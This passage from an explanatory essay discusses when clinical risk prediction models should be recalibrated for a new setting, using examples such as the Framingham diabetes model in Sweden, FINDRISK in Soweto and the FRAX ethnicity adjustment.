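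They imagine that Hospital A develops a model for cancer recurrence and Hospital B finds it miscalibrated because the two hospitals' pathologists examine tumours differently. If Hospital B's method is unusual, the version recalibrated there will be worse than the original almost everywhere else. If Hospital B is about to adopt Hospital A's method, the recalibrated version will soon be worse even at Hospital B. Only someone who knows about the pathologists' methods can tell which version to use.

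Knowing the cause can also help elsewhere. A family history of prostate cancer predicted the disease more strongly in ordinary medical records than in research data, because researchers ask everyone about their relatives, while doctors tend to note only striking cases, such as a close relative who had an aggressive cancer when young. Anyone who knows this can choose the right model for a new clinic without collecting new outcomes. Swaminathan and colleagues contrast this with calls for "local" recalibration, which don't specify whether local means a country, a city or a ward. About 5,000 American hospitals have an intensive care unit, often with fewer than five beds, and few of them could validate a model on their own patients.

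The diabetes study contains an example of a hidden cause. In Sweden, the clinical Framingham model predicted 78% more cases than occurred. The researchers had left HDL cholesterol out of the formula because more than three quarters of the participants had no measurement of it. Higher HDL cholesterol lowers predicted risk, so leaving it out raised the predictions. Among the 664 people with a measurement, the full model predicted 26% too few cases. A Swedish clinic that recalibrated the incomplete formula would have lowered its predictions. If it later added HDL cholesterol but kept the recalibration, it would be lowering predictions that were already too low.

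The same study suggests a way to improve FINDRISK for Soweto. The score sorts people into categories by waist size, using international cut-offs. Fortuin‐de Smidt and colleagues cite evidence that the usual warning level for women, 80 cm, is too low for Black South African women, and that 91.8 cm may suit them better. Shrinking everyone's predictions with a lower slope would leave these cut-offs in place, while changing the waist categories might also improve how the model ranks people by risk.

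But the causes are often guesses. Many of the explanations that Swaminathan and colleagues collect from other studies are hedged with "may" or "could". One overprediction in Australia has two possible explanations: more people had started taking statins and blood pressure drugs, and the new study defined cardiovascular disease differently. Swaminathan and colleagues concede that a thorough investigation needs expertise and data that may not exist, and they don't oppose recalibration itself. In their hospital example, the harm comes mostly from using the adjusted model elsewhere or keeping it after conditions change. The adjusted version is usually better for Hospital B's own patients this year.

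One reason to adjust anyway is that patients get the wrong treatment while researchers look for the cause. South Asian women in west London, for example, had about twice the predicted risk and little to gain from waiting for an explanation. Van Calster and colleagues recommend considering an update whenever a model is poorly calibrated in a new setting. Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, describes a study by Agata Foryciarz and colleagues that compared two ways of making heart risk models fairer. Recalibrating the model for each group matched treatment guidelines better than forcing the groups' error rates to be equal. A hospital could sensibly adjust first, as long as it keeps the original model, looks for the cause and checks the correction again when its tests or treatments change.

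Adjusting first is riskier when the recorded outcome may be a poor measure of the true one, as cost was for illness in the care-management algorithm. The dispute over FRAX is partly about what the fracture data can support. Its American version gives Black, Asian and Hispanic patients lower fracture risks than white patients with the same risk factors. Vyas and colleagues criticized this in 2020, and the International Osteoporosis Foundation (2020) replied that leaving out ethnicity would do more harm than good. An American task force has since recommended removing the adjustment, a change the International Osteoporosis Foundation (2024) opposes. Hip fractures nearly always bring people to hospital, so the records for each group should be fairly complete. Many spinal fractures are never diagnosed, and if doctors miss them more often in some groups, the adjustment will be too large for those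 groups. The evidence for adjusting by ethnicity is therefore stronger for FRAX's hip fracture risk than for its combined risk of several kinds of fracture.
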